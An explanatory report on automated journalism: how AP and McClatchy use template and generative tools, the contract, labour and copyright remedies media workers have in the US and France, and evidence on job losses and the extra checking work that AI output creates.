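# Automated journalism and media workers: effects on jobs, and the legal remedies used against AI-driven change

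## What automated journalism is and which legal protections media workers have

Automated journalism is the use of software to produce news text, audio, images or video, with or without human editing before publication. News organisations took it up in the 2010s, using programs that turn tables of figures into short reports. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have added systems that can write or rework almost any text. The change affects all media workers, meaning anyone who makes news for pay: reporters, photographers, producers, presenters, freelancers and sub-editors (copy editors in American usage), who check, cut and headline copy. Losing a job or paid work because software now does the tasks is usually called displacement. The rules that media workers can use against displacement, or against the introduction of the software itself, are mostly older than the software and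 are spread across contract, labour and copyright law.

### One story through each kind of software

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its reports on company results in July 2014. Until then, its business staff had worked through the figures and rewritten the companies' announcements by hand. In AP's notice to customers, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford put the manual output at about 300 reports a quarter and the automated output at up to 4,400.

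The software was a template system, which fills pre-written sentences with structured data such as company results or sports scores. AP's journalists planned the structure of the reports with a supplier, Automated Insights. When a company published its results, the software read the new figures from data kept by a second firm, Zacks Investment Research, and within seconds produced a story of 150 to 300 words in AP's house style.

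Wile's *This Is What A News Story Written By Robots Looks Like* includes a sample story about Walt Disney. Its headline reports a 33 percent rise in first-quarter net income, which can be calculated from that quarter's $1.84 billion and the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. Earnings per share were $1.03, and analysts surveyed by Zacks had expected 92 cents, so the first sentence describes Disney as "beating analysts' estimates". If the company had earned 85 cents per share, the template would have needed a phrase for a disappointing quarter there instead. The story then reports revenue and the share price in the same way. It gives no reason for the rise in income, because a template can report only what someone has entered as data, and the data did not include reasons.

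AP planned to have staff check every report before publication at first, and later to publish most of them without that check and spot-check the feed. Both count as human oversight, which is review by a person with the authority to correct or stop machine output, but the second involves less of it. Labour agreements differ on when the review must happen and who must do it. Spot-checking is easier to defend when reports are built from a template, because there are few sources of error. By early 2015, according to White in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, almost all the mistakes AP saw came from someone entering a wrong number at the start.

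By then, AP's output had passed 3,000 stories a quarter. Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016), citing a study by three accounting researchers, reported that output exceeded 4,000 by late 2015, up from about 400 (slightly more than AP's own figure for the earlier level). The researchers also found that AP had not covered 57 percent of the companies at all before automation, so a good part of the new output did not replace stories written by people.

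Lou Ferrara, AP's managing editor for business news, said that the agency was not eliminating any jobs and that the aim was "to free journalists to do more journalism and less data processing". Robbie Allen, the founder of Automated Insights, told Wile that no installation of the company's software had ever replaced jobs. Both were speaking at the launch, before the system had covered an earnings season, and AP had just invested in Automated Insights. AP later estimated that automation had freed about 20 percent of the time staff used to spend on earnings reports, which is much less than 20 percent of their total working time.

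A generative tool is a system built on a large AI model that writes, rewrites, summarises, translates or voices material on request, without needing a table of data. McClatchy, a newspaper chain serving nearly 30 American markets, introduced one called the "content scaling agent" in its newsrooms. It runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how the tool works, based on screenshots and accounts of a staff meeting in March 2026.

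On 9 April 2026 the Miami Herald, a McClatchy paper, published a story of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about the grocery chain Publix, which was considering retiring the scales its customers had used to weigh themselves for decades. On 17 April an AI tool's version of the story came out as a bulleted "What to Know" summary with a link to the original. It was 212 words long, including a notice that AI had produced it. To adapt a story, a journalist gives the tool a link to the published article, selects up to five target audiences and sets a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool then writes a new version in the paper's style. It can also turn the article into a script for a short video, or into an explainer of 400 to 800 words phrased to do well on Google.

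McClatchy says a person must review each version before publication. This review differs from AP's spot checks because nobody wrote the sentences in advance, so the editor has to compare the new text with the original and look for anything the model dropped, changed or made up. The tool also works from a colleague's finished story. Ariane Lange, vice chair of the union at the Sacramento Bee, another McClatchy paper, gave the example of a report on a change in the local school district, from which the tool might generate a slightly different version. Lange said in CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) that the tool's purpose is to increase the volume of content. It therefore raises questions about whose work the result is and whose name belongs on it, in addition to the question AP's software raised about who does a task.

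### Which tasks software now does

Newsrooms use AI far more for transcription and translation than for rewriting. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026. Of those that answered, 78% used AI in some way for transcription and translation. For most other tasks, including copy-editing and image creation, the share was 21% to 40%. Few newsrooms used software that runs without a person at each step, with 10% doing so for transcription and 4% or less for any other task.

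Most respondents to that survey were editors-in-chief, publishers and other managers, who answered for their whole newsroom. Individual journalists report less AI use. In a late 2024 survey of 1,004 British journalists, the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* found 49% using AI at least monthly for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 30% for grammar checks and copy-editing. Some 16% had it write parts of articles, such as headlines, and 10% had it write first drafts. Only 4% used it to generate audio, which includes reading text aloud in an invented voice or an imitation of a real one. Those figures are two years old and certainly too low for today. However, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that only 41% used AI to transcribe or summarise interviews and audio in a more recent survey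 of nearly 1,900 journalists by Cision, a public relations company.

### Where the legal protections come from

Journalists seldom have much say in which AI tools they get. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of some two hundred works on AI in journalism, describes adoption as mostly top-down and led by vendors. A worker who wants to influence the decision therefore needs a right that a court, an arbitrator or an agency will enforce. A company's AI policy is usually a poor substitute, since an employer can generally withdraw a policy it issued unilaterally. McClatchy, for example, took its public AI guidelines offline in April 2026. Unions also want help with the law. In a survey of thirty journalists' unions from 19 European countries for the European Federation of Journalists' *Study on AI and work in the media sector* (2026), 87.5% of those answering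 wanted legal guidance on copyright, data use and algorithmic transparency, and 62.5% wanted model contract clauses.

Enforceable rights come from six sources. The most immediate is the individual contract, which the worker who signed it can enforce. In the United States, the worker goes to an ordinary court, or to a private arbitrator if the contract requires it. In France, employees go to the *conseil de prud'hommes*, a labour court where half the judges come from the employers' side and half from the employees'. A well-known presenter may be able to negotiate a clause on AI, but a junior reporter normally signs what the employer has drafted.

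A collective agreement is a binding contract between an employer and a union that sets pay and working conditions for a group of workers. In the United States, the union enforces it by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement. If the two sides cannot settle the complaint, it goes to arbitration, where a neutral person both sides have agreed to use makes a binding decision. Individual employees usually cannot go to arbitration without the union. TheWrap reported that the unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star filed grievances over McClatchy's tool in April 2026, alleging that the company had ignored clauses requiring advance notice of any "major technological change". The union at Politico, a political news outlet, had already used the same process in a dispute over notice and human oversight. In France, employees can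 also rely on a collective agreement themselves before the *conseil de prud'hommes*.

When a collective agreement does not cover an issue, or does not exist yet, American unions can rely on bargaining rights set by law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires private employers to negotiate in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions with a union that most of the employees in the group have chosen. If an employer refuses, the union can file an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that administers the act. This is a complaint that an employer or a union has broken federal labour law. The agency's lawyers then decide whether to prosecute, so the union does not control its own case. The act also requires employers only to negotiate, so an employer that bargains honestly and reaches deadlock may in many circumstances make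 the change without the union's agreement.

French law also gives information and consultation rights to the works council (*comité social et économique*, or CSE), an elected body of employee representatives with no equivalent in American law. In companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult the council before introducing new technology. The council can bring in an outside expert, largely at the employer's expense, before giving its opinion, which does not bind the employer. If management skips the consultation, the council can ask the ordinary civil court (*tribunal judiciaire*) for an interim order, a fast provisional decision made before any full trial. French councils have already sought such orders over AI tools.

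Dismissal law applies once the employer has decided to end the job. An employee in France can ask the *conseil de prud'hommes* to rule that the dismissal lacked a "real and serious" cause. The French labour code accepts technological change as one of the economic reasons for dismissal, so the exact reason in the dismissal letter matters. A company with at least 50 employees that wants to dismiss ten or more within 30 days must also draw up a redundancy plan with redeployment and support measures. The labour administration has to approve the plan, and employees, unions or the works council can challenge that approval in the administrative courts. In the United States, most employees work "at will", meaning the employer may dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. But federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and employees or their union can sue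 in federal court if the employer doesn't give it.

The last group is rights in the work, the name and the voice. The owner of these rights can sue in the civil courts, but the writer of an article often does not own it. Under American copyright law, the employer counts as the author of what staff write as part of their job. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, relied on that position at the March meeting and said of reporters' stories, "It belongs to us". French law treats the journalist as the author but transfers most rights to exploit the work to the employer, while the journalist keeps the right to be named. Names and voices have separate rules, which vary by state in the United States.

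### Why staff, freelancers and non-union workers stand differently

An American collective agreement covers everyone in the group for which the union bargains, including workers who never joined, so "non-union" describes the workplace more than the person. A newsroom without a recognised union has no collective agreement, and therefore no grievance procedure or arbitrator, and the employer has no duty to bargain.

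McClatchy's union and non-union newsrooms can be roughly compared because the company introduced the same AI tool in both. At the Sacramento Bee, where the contract lets reporters withhold their bylines, more than 30 of the 40 journalists did so, CapRadio reported, and the AI versions appeared under an editor's name. The unionised Miami Herald labels its AI versions as AI products "based on original work by" the reporter. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, labels them "reporting by", followed by the reporter's name. Vetter told staff "we're going to use their name" where a contract gives reporters no power to remove a byline.

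Staff without a union still have their individual contracts and any protections under dismissal law. The National Labor Relations Act also protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union, though many non-union staff probably don't know this. An employer that fires reporters for signing a joint letter against an AI tool therefore risks a charge before the National Labor Relations Board. The act does not cover editors with real power to hire, discipline or dismiss staff.

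Freelancers who are genuinely independent contractors have no statutory right to bargain, and if they agree on minimum fees they may run into antitrust law, which treats them as competing businesses. They also usually have no dismissal to contest, because a client who starts using software for translations or summaries can stop giving them work. Yet freelancers work with the same technology as other journalists. After adjusting for age and gender, the Reuters Institute found no significant link between British journalists' type of contract and how often they used AI.

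Copyright is the one area where American freelancers may be better placed than staff journalists. Freelancers normally own the rights to their articles until they sign them away, so a publisher may need permission to feed an article into a generative tool. Many publishers' standard terms ask freelancers to transfer those rights, and signing them can remove the advantage.

French freelancers have much stronger legal protection. The labour code presumes that a professional journalist who works for a press company for pay is an employee, even if paid by the article, unless the company proves otherwise. A freelancer whose commissions stop can therefore argue before the employment tribunal (*conseil de prud'hommes*) that the company has dismissed an employee. The presumption covers only people who earn most of their living from regular journalism, so it excludes occasional contributors.

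## Jobs lost to automation and jobs lost to falling revenue

News organisations were cutting jobs long before generative tools existed. According to federal survey data, American newsrooms employed about 114,000 people in 2008 and about 85,000 in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. So when an employer buys software and then cuts a post, the software isn't necessarily the reason. The software has displaced the post if the post would still exist in the counterfactual, where the employer has the same readers and revenue but not the software.

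Suppose a newspaper loses so much advertising that it would have to cut two of its ten sub-editors even without automation. It buys a tool that corrects copy, and it cuts five. Automation then accounts for three of the five lost posts. Outsiders can't see that split because they don't know how many posts the newspaper would have cut without the tool. The newspaper can attribute all five cuts to falling revenue or all five to AI, and either explanation would be partly true.

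The effect on jobs also depends on whether one counts particular posts or the total. If the same newspaper spent the savings on three new reporters, it would have displaced three sub-editors but would employ as many people as it would have without the tool. By AP's own account, automating its earnings reports displaced no one.

### Jobs lost because readers and money went elsewhere

Many publishers rely on Google to send them readers and earn advertising revenue from the visits. Since May 2024 Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its links, and a reader who finds the answer there has less reason to click. Journalists can therefore lose their jobs because AI reduces revenue, even if it does none of their work. These losses aren't displacement in the sense used here, because a newsroom that banned every AI tool would have lost the same readers.

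Several publishers have attributed job cuts to falling online traffic. GRV Media, a British sports publisher, cut around 60 content jobs in the last four months of 2025 and blamed falling traffic from Google (Tobitt, 2026, *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*). Its monthly users had dropped by about 65%, and it closed around 12 sites. Future, which owns TechRadar, gave the same reason for layoffs in autumn 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*). The Washington Post cut more than 300 of its roughly 800 newsroom journalists in February 2026. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, cited factors including a steep fall in online traffic amid the rise of generative AI (Pew Research Center).

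It is hard to tell how much of the lost traffic is due to AI. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) followed 30 large news sites. In the first version of the paper, they estimated that traffic fell by about 13% relative to big retail sites after August 2024. Google also changed its ranking algorithm that month, so AI summaries may explain only part of the fall. In a revised version of April 2026, they analysed visits from search engines and direct visits to the sites separately. Before May 2024, direct visits were falling while search visits held up. After May 2024, both fell, which fits the arrival of Google's AI Overviews but doesn't prove they were the cause.

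The main causal analysis in the revised version measures the narrower effect of telling AI companies' crawlers to stay out of a site. Sites that did this lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks, possibly because chatbots then mentioned them less often. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The analysis also stops in May 2024, before Google's summaries had spread and before any of today's models existed, so it is a poor guide to how many readers publishers lose to AI now.

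Revenue doesn't always fall when traffic does. Newsweek's traffic fell by around 75% in a year, and the company laid off staff in several teams during 2026. Yet its chief executive expected revenue to pass $100 million for the first time, thanks to an advertising-technology business, a rankings business and video.

Other employers ran short of money for reasons largely unrelated to AI. The BBC plans to cut up to 2,000 jobs as its licence fee income declines, and NPR, the American public radio network, had to make up for the end of federal subsidies to its member stations. In France, Les Echos-Le Parisien, a newspaper group owned by the luxury company LVMH, announced in mid-2026 that it would cut about 60 posts because of recurring losses. All the posts were outside the newsrooms, mainly in sales, advertising and IT, according to Journal du Net's *Le groupe Les Echos-Le Parisien annonce la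 suppression d'une soixantaine de postes* (2026).

### Layoff counts and unfilled vacancies

Two organisations keep running counts of job cuts in the news industry. Tobitt, who compiles the count for the British trade publication Press Gazette, found at least 3,444 cuts in the UK and the US in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024 and about 42% fewer than in 2023. She relies mainly on announcements by larger companies, so the true number is probably much higher. Her count also includes some jobs in product and commercial teams.

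The other count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) puts US news job cuts at 2,254 for the first eleven months of 2025, half the figure for the same months of 2024. That is fairly close to the American share of Tobitt's total, which was about two thirds, or some 2,300 posts.

During those eleven months, employers in all industries cited AI for 54,694 job cuts, more than three times as many as in 2023 and 2024 together. News layoffs halved just as AI was becoming a common explanation for layoffs elsewhere, so it is difficult to blame generative tools for most of the losses up to 2025. The drop doesn't rule out some effect from AI, because newsrooms that have already cut thousands of people have fewer left to lay off.

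The total for 2026 will almost certainly be higher. By 21 October, six of the biggest entries in Tobitt's 2026 list already added up to roughly as many jobs as all of 2025: up to 2,000 at the BBC, 432 at the American broadcaster Scripps, 340 at Channel 4, up to 315 casual staff at The Guardian, more than 300 at The Washington Post and around 180 at BuzzFeed. The comparison is rough because the BBC and Channel 4 figures include many people who aren't journalists. Of the six employers, only Scripps named its own use of AI among the reasons.

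Layoff counts also miss most of the posts that disappear without anyone losing a job. Scripps closed 126 open roles on top of its 432 cuts, and NPR left eight positions empty. PBS, the American public television network, closed 100 roles in 2025 but laid off only 34 people. An employer may leave a vacancy unfilled because it can't afford the salary, and NPR and PBS both had budget gaps to close. It may also leave the post empty because software has made it unnecessary, and only that is displacement. This kind of displacement is probably the easiest for an employer to carry out, since nobody has to be dismissed, and it is the hardest to prove, because no dismissed worker is there to complain.

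### Employers that give AI as the reason

American employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, according to Challenger figures summarised on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). In November, employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October. Cuts for all reasons rose by only 71%, to 75,321, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The technology did not change that much in a month, so the jump must come mostly from which companies announced cuts and which reasons they gave.

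Employers have motives both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. But an employer has good reason not to mention AI if its collective agreement restricts replacement by AI, or if it is French and may have to defend a dismissal letter in court. Companies can also announce cuts years before the software is in place. CFi.CN cites a plan by Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply staff through automation by 2030.

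One way to test a claim that AI eliminated a job is to ask which tasks the software has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast similarly advise employers that their plans must name the work that AI changes. If an employer can't name that work, the job was probably cut for some other reason.

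Scripps comes closest to passing this test. Its chief executive, Adam Symson, announced 268 of the year's cuts in August 2026, mostly at local television stations, and said the company was leaning into "AI, automation, technology and the centralisation of some roles". In about a dozen markets it is introducing news broadcasts without anchors, in which AI helps with the transitions between pre-recorded segments. The task is identifiable, and several anchors who used to do it have left. But Symson also cited centralisation, which a broadcaster can do without AI. News 12, a local broadcaster in the New York area, reportedly did something similar in July when it replaced the programmes for four areas with a single one. Symson's statement does not break down the cuts by reason.

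GB News, a British television channel, proposed in July 2026 to cut up to 90 jobs, about a third of its workforce. It believes it can run with fewer people because it has automated some of its workflows, and it has broadcast AI-generated sports bulletins since 2024. It also lost £22 million in the year to May 2025, which is a large enough loss to be a reason to cut jobs even without automation. Automation may explain less about why GB News wants to cut jobs than about how it expects to keep all its programmes on air with fewer staff.

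Axios, an American news site, cut 11 newsroom roles from its news desk, visuals and social media teams in March 2026. Its publisher, Nicholas Johnston, told staff that the company was starting to see how AI could automate some tasks and "focus humans on our most consequential work". In August Axios eliminated its data visualisation team, which once had 13 designers and developers. Danielle Alberti, who managed the team, wrote that she had sometimes joked about trying to automate herself out of a job. Her joke is weak evidence that automation caused the cut, although even before generative tools, templates were good at turning data into charts in a house style.

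Business Insider gave both explanations. When it cut about 21% of its staff in May 2025, its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told them that the company had to be able to survive sharp drops in traffic and that it was embracing AI. The traffic accounted for the size of the cut, while AI was part of the plan for the remaining company. Its owner, the German group Axel Springer, may soon combine job cuts with greater use of AI again in Britain. In October 2026, Editor and Publisher's *Telegraph faces reported job cuts as owner pursues AI-driven overhaul* reported that about 100 jobs were at risk at The Telegraph, where Axel Springer is reorganising the editorial operation and expanding its use of AI.

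### Job postings at 30 news publishers

Zhao and Berman studied whom publishers were trying to hire instead of relying on employers' explanations. They used job postings from Revelio Labs, which collects advertisements from many sources and links each one to an employer and an occupation. To choose their 30 publishers, they started with sites whose industry code is newspaper publishing and manually removed news aggregators and other sites that didn't fit. The code is broad, so the sample includes The New York Times and The Guardian but also CNN, the sports broadcaster ESPN and the games site IGN. All the publishers are large, so the sample has no small local papers.

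The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare job postings before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They subtracted the change in postings for all other roles from the change in postings for editorial and content-production roles. If publishers were replacing journalists with AI, editorial postings should have done worse than the rest, making the result negative. The result was about +7.6 postings, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 12.3. Because the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

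However, an estimate in counts can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. The following numbers are invented.

| Postings | Before | After | Change | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial roles | 20 | 16 | −4 | −20% |
| Other roles | 100 | 80 | −20 | −20% |

Both groups lost a fifth of their postings, so subtracting the percentage changes would give zero. The estimate here instead subtracts the changes in the number of postings, −4 − (−20) = +16, which looks like a big relative gain for journalists. This method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have gained or lost the same *number* of postings. That is hard to believe when one group started with 20 postings and the other with 100.

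Zhao and Berman partly answer this, because they also looked at the editorial share of all postings and found it flat or rising. In the invented example, the share is 16.7% both before and after (20 of 120, then 16 of 96). If the real share rose, editorial postings held up better than the others in percentage terms, and the difference in size alone can't explain the positive estimate. If the share was flat, as in the invented example, the difference in size alone could explain it.

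The editorial share of job postings can rise even when publishers are looking for fewer journalists. For example, if editorial postings fell from 20 to 18 and other postings fell from 100 to 80, the editorial share would rise from 16.7% to 18.4%.

The comparison group is also a problem, because generative AI affects the work of publishers' other staff too, including software developers, marketers and customer service workers. If it reduced demand for both groups, the subtraction would hide some of the effect on journalists. The safest conclusion is that these publishers did not reduce their demand for journalists more than their demand for other staff.

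That finding applies only to an early period, which Zhao and Berman give as November 2022 to May 2024. They give no separate dates for the postings, but some must be earlier because the comparison includes the time before ChatGPT. By May 2024, ChatGPT had been available to publishers for eighteen months, and McClatchy's staff meeting about its own tool was almost two years away. Several of the 30 publishers have since made deep cuts, including The Washington Post, Business Insider and BuzzFeed.

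Postings also don't measure employment, as Zhao and Berman caution, because a company can advertise jobs while laying people off. People Inc, whose main site is in the sample, laid off 226 people in October 2025 after hiring 320 in the previous year. NBC News, also in the sample, cut about 150 jobs that month while its parent news group had about 140 openings. In both cases, a count of postings would have shown the hiring but not the layoffs.

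Zhao and Berman also found that the number of new article pages fell moderately, while images, interactive elements and advertising technology increased. This is consistent with the hiring data. If publishers had been using AI to write in place of journalists, they might have published more text, since each article would cost less. Like the hiring data, these findings describe large publishers in an early phase, and McClatchy has since chosen the opposite course.

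### Freelancers and the most exposed occupations

Layoff counts and job postings capture little of what happens to freelancers. For example, a magazine that used to send a translator ten articles a week might now send two, and ask the translator to correct machine translations of the other eight at a lower rate. The translator would lose most of this income to software without the magazine announcing a layoff or withdrawing a job posting. Such cases are probably common, because most newsrooms in the *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* already used AI for transcription and translation. Zhao and Berman cite research by Demirci and colleagues on online freelancing platforms, where the shift in demand for tasks exposed to AI is easier to see than in the labour market as a whole.

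Casual staff are in a similar position. In October 2026 The Guardian announced that it would stop using casuals, who work regular shifts without being formally employed. According to the National Union of Journalists, 370 people had done such work in the previous 14 months, and the paper will replace them with 45 to 55 employees, most of them part-time. The union estimates that this will leave about 30% of the casuals' workload uncovered. Tobitt mentions no role for AI in the decision. If software later takes over the uncovered work, that displacement won't appear in any count.

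Researchers usually measure an occupation's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Translators, writers and proofreaders are near the top of a widely used index by Eloundou and colleagues, which Zhao and Berman also cite. But exposure only measures what software could do. A highly exposed worker may keep the job and get more done, so the index is more useful for deciding where to look for displacement than for estimating how much there is.

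Production is an obvious place to look for newsroom jobs lost to AI, because sub-editors rework existing text, which is what generative tools do best. The French trade publisher Infopro has cited AI in cutting sub-editors' posts. But employers were also cutting production jobs in other ways. In November 2025, shortly after buying The Dallas Morning News, Hearst planned to eliminate the paper's copy desk and outsource the production of its print pages, which the union said would cut 26 jobs. AP is moving photo and video production to India. The New York Daily News laid off much of its print production team after introducing "generic fonts", according to its union. A sub-editor whose job disappears in 2026 may therefore have lost it to a contractor or a standard page design, so any estimate of the jobs lost to AI has to allow for these other causes.

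Presenters and producers of routine bulletins come next, judging by Scripps and GB News, although GB News doesn't expect its own presenters to be affected. This would have been hard to predict from the Reuters Institute's late 2024 survey, which found hardly any use of AI to generate audio. The likely reason is that broadcasters can save a lot by automating a whole programme format, even if few journalists use such tools day to day.

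Reporters who gather new information seem less exposed to automation, because someone has to attend meetings and persuade sources to talk. They are much less protected against falling revenue. The Washington Post closed its sports and books departments and greatly reduced its foreign staff. The New York Daily News was losing six of the ten reporters on its national desk, according to its union. Neither employer suggested that software would write the stories instead.

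### The publishers' case and the unions' case

The argument over whether AI saves or destroys journalists' jobs predates the current tools. *Without journalists, there is no journalism* (Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 223 works from the previous two decades and found that journalists both feared for their jobs and hoped to escape routine tasks. Publishers and unions now make more specific claims, and they disagree mainly about what would have happened to jobs without AI.

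Publishers say that without AI many titles would close. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that McClatchy's executives told employees at a virtual meeting in November 2026 that the local journalism on which the company had long depended was no longer a viable business. If they are right, it makes little sense to compare a newsroom that has AI with the same newsroom without it, because the second would soon be unable to pay anyone. On this view, a tool that lets eight people produce a paper that used to need twelve has saved eight jobs. Publishers add that the savings can pay for work that software can't do. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Greg Farmer, McClatchy's vice president of local news, promised staff investment in journalism that is "differentiated, consequential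 and difficult to replicate".

Our Dogs, a British weekly founded in 1895, stopped publishing in autumn 2026 after losing £390,000 on a turnover of £1.1 million. It blamed falling advertising, rising employment costs and a new rival magazine from the Royal Kennel Club. Cheaper production would have helped only with the employment costs.

Extra AI-written content may not earn publishers much. USA Today Co, the largest American newspaper chain, told staff in September 2026 that "growing audience by producing more content isn't as effective as it once was". Reach, the largest commercial publisher in Britain, said the same month that it would put less emphasis on the volume of stories. If they are right, using AI to produce more versions of each story will do little to keep a publication in business, and any financial benefit will have to come from employing fewer people.

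Unions say AI gives managers an excuse to cut jobs the software can't do. McClatchy laid off more than 90 people before Columbia Journalism Review published *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026), in which Ariane Lange of the Sacramento Bee says, "AI is clearly part of the plan moving forward." Michael Lycklama, who chairs the union at the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, told Mills Rodrigo that staff had seen "no kind of plan or roadmap". Kristine Sherred, who chairs the union at the company's papers in Washington state, asked how a local paper could carry on without anyone covering city hall. A generative tool can rework a report on a council meeting only after somebody has written it.

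The kind of job loss in the union argument fits the usual definition of displacement badly. Managers cut a post because they expect a tool to make up for it, but the tool doesn't. The loss passes the counterfactual test, since the post would still exist without the tool, yet colleagues take on the work or it stops. To make this case, a union has to show that the employer would have cut less without the tool, and falling revenue is always a possible rival explanation. Farmer, for instance, justified the September layoffs by citing a lack of subscriber interest.

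The best evidence would be a record of whether software, a colleague, an outside contractor or nobody does each task after a job is cut. Employers hold most of that evidence in staffing plans and the usage logs of their tools, which is one reason unions demand information about AI as well as limits on its use.

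## How the work changes: time saved, checking and editorial judgement

Software can change a journalist's job considerably without eliminating it, and layoff counts don't capture these changes. It can remove tasks, such as transcribing interviews. It can also add tasks, such as prompting a generative tool, checking its output and correcting its mistakes. Managers who expect the tool to save time may require more stories from each journalist. Journalists may also lose skill because they no longer practise a task, or discretion because company policy or the software now determines what they used to decide themselves. A newsroom can experience all of these changes at once.

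### How a tool that saves time can lengthen the day

Imagine a reporter who writes six short stories in a seven-hour day. Each takes 70 minutes, of which 40 go on gathering information and 30 on drafting. A generative tool then saves 20 minutes of drafting per story, but the reporter needs 12 minutes to check the draft against the notes. That leaves a saving of 8 minutes per story, or 48 minutes a day. The editor sees the reporter finishing early and asks for a seventh story. (All these numbers are invented.)

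| Minutes per day | Six stories, no tool | Six stories with the tool | Seven stories with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 240 | 240 | 280 |
| Drafting | 180 | 60 | 70 |
| Checking the tool's draft | 0 | 72 | 84 |
| Total | 420 | 372 | 434 |

The seventh story takes 62 minutes, which is more than the tool had saved, so the reporter now works 14 minutes longer than before the newspaper bought it. The tool frees enough time for an extra story only if a reporter already writes eight a day. Anyone who writes fewer and takes on another has to stay late or do something less thoroughly. Checking is the easiest thing to cut, from 12 minutes a story to 10, because nobody will notice until a mistake gets through.

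An editor who counts only stories will see output rise by 17% and may reasonably call the tool a success. But the reporter has had to do more within the same hours, which labour researchers call work intensification. In France, where employers have a legal duty to protect their employees' health, intensification can also be challenged in court as a health risk.

The result depends heavily on how long checking takes. If each check took 2 minutes, the reporter could write the seventh story and still finish 56 minutes early. Publishers can't tell whether a tool saves time without knowing how long the checks take, and few seem to have measured it.

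### What a check costs

Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations what it costs to have a person check AI output. None had measured this, but an editor at the regional daily Bergens Tidende gave estimates. The newspaper doesn't currently let AI write its reporters' stories, but it uses AI to write a short version of each finished story, which the reporter checks before an editor looks at it.

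Jan Stian Vold, development editor at Bergens Tidende, estimates that a reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check a generated summary, and an editor another minute or two. Writing the summary by hand takes three to five minutes. At the slow end, the two checks together take about as long as writing it, although an editor would presumably read a summary written by a reporter too. The paper publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day, so even if checking took no time, the whole newsroom would save at most 100 minutes a day.

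Vold guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. He told Trattner that the mistakes were "almost never hallucinations", meaning facts the model has made up. But Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at the paper's owner, Schibsted Media, said hallucinations were "surprisingly common". They may both be right, because Vold was describing summaries of a text the reporter had just finished, while Johansson was speaking of AI-generated content in general. Both work for organisations that help fund Trattner's research centre.

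Checking takes little time at Bergens Tidende largely because the person checking wrote the original. Someone who didn't write the story must first find out what a correct version would contain. Vold's estimates may therefore not apply to a tool like McClatchy's, which lets one journalist produce new versions of a colleague's article. Trattner also cites a survey of 3,200 office workers by the software company Workday, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved, compared with 60% in the invented example.

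Software can do some of the checking. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. Across the newsrooms that used this system in October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. This spares journalists some of the worst suggestions, but they still have to check the rest.

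### New checking work in the 2025 Norwegian election

*The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) follows four Norwegian newsrooms (the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet) through the parliamentary election of September 2025. It draws on 13 interviews with nine people, held between January and November. Four were managers responsible for AI, interviewed both before and after the election. The other five were journalists working on their outlets' party selection quizzes, which show voters which parties share their views on political issues. About 2.9 million users completed NRK's quiz, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

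They chose an election because newsrooms are especially careful during one, so errors that get through then probably get through at other times too. Nine people is a small sample, and Reisjå was on study leave from a job at NRK. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how AI changed particular tasks than of how common those changes are.

Several projects failed because they produced more material than anyone could check. NRK and TV2 had hoped to fact-check politicians automatically during live debates. NRK's AI manager said that a debate might contain 300 claims, of which perhaps three were worth a journalist's attention, and that the software couldn't identify them. NRK had similar trouble when it analysed TikTok videos, because 10,000 AI-generated fact checks were too many for its staff to go through by hand, just as 10,000 videos were.

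For a Finnish trial described in *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (2025), Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila built a tool that read more than 170 channels on the messaging service Telegram every day and summarised posts relevant to Finland, with a link to each original. Journalists no longer had to monitor the channels themselves, but they still had to decide whether the posts were true. Only 11 of the more than 30 journalists invited took part.

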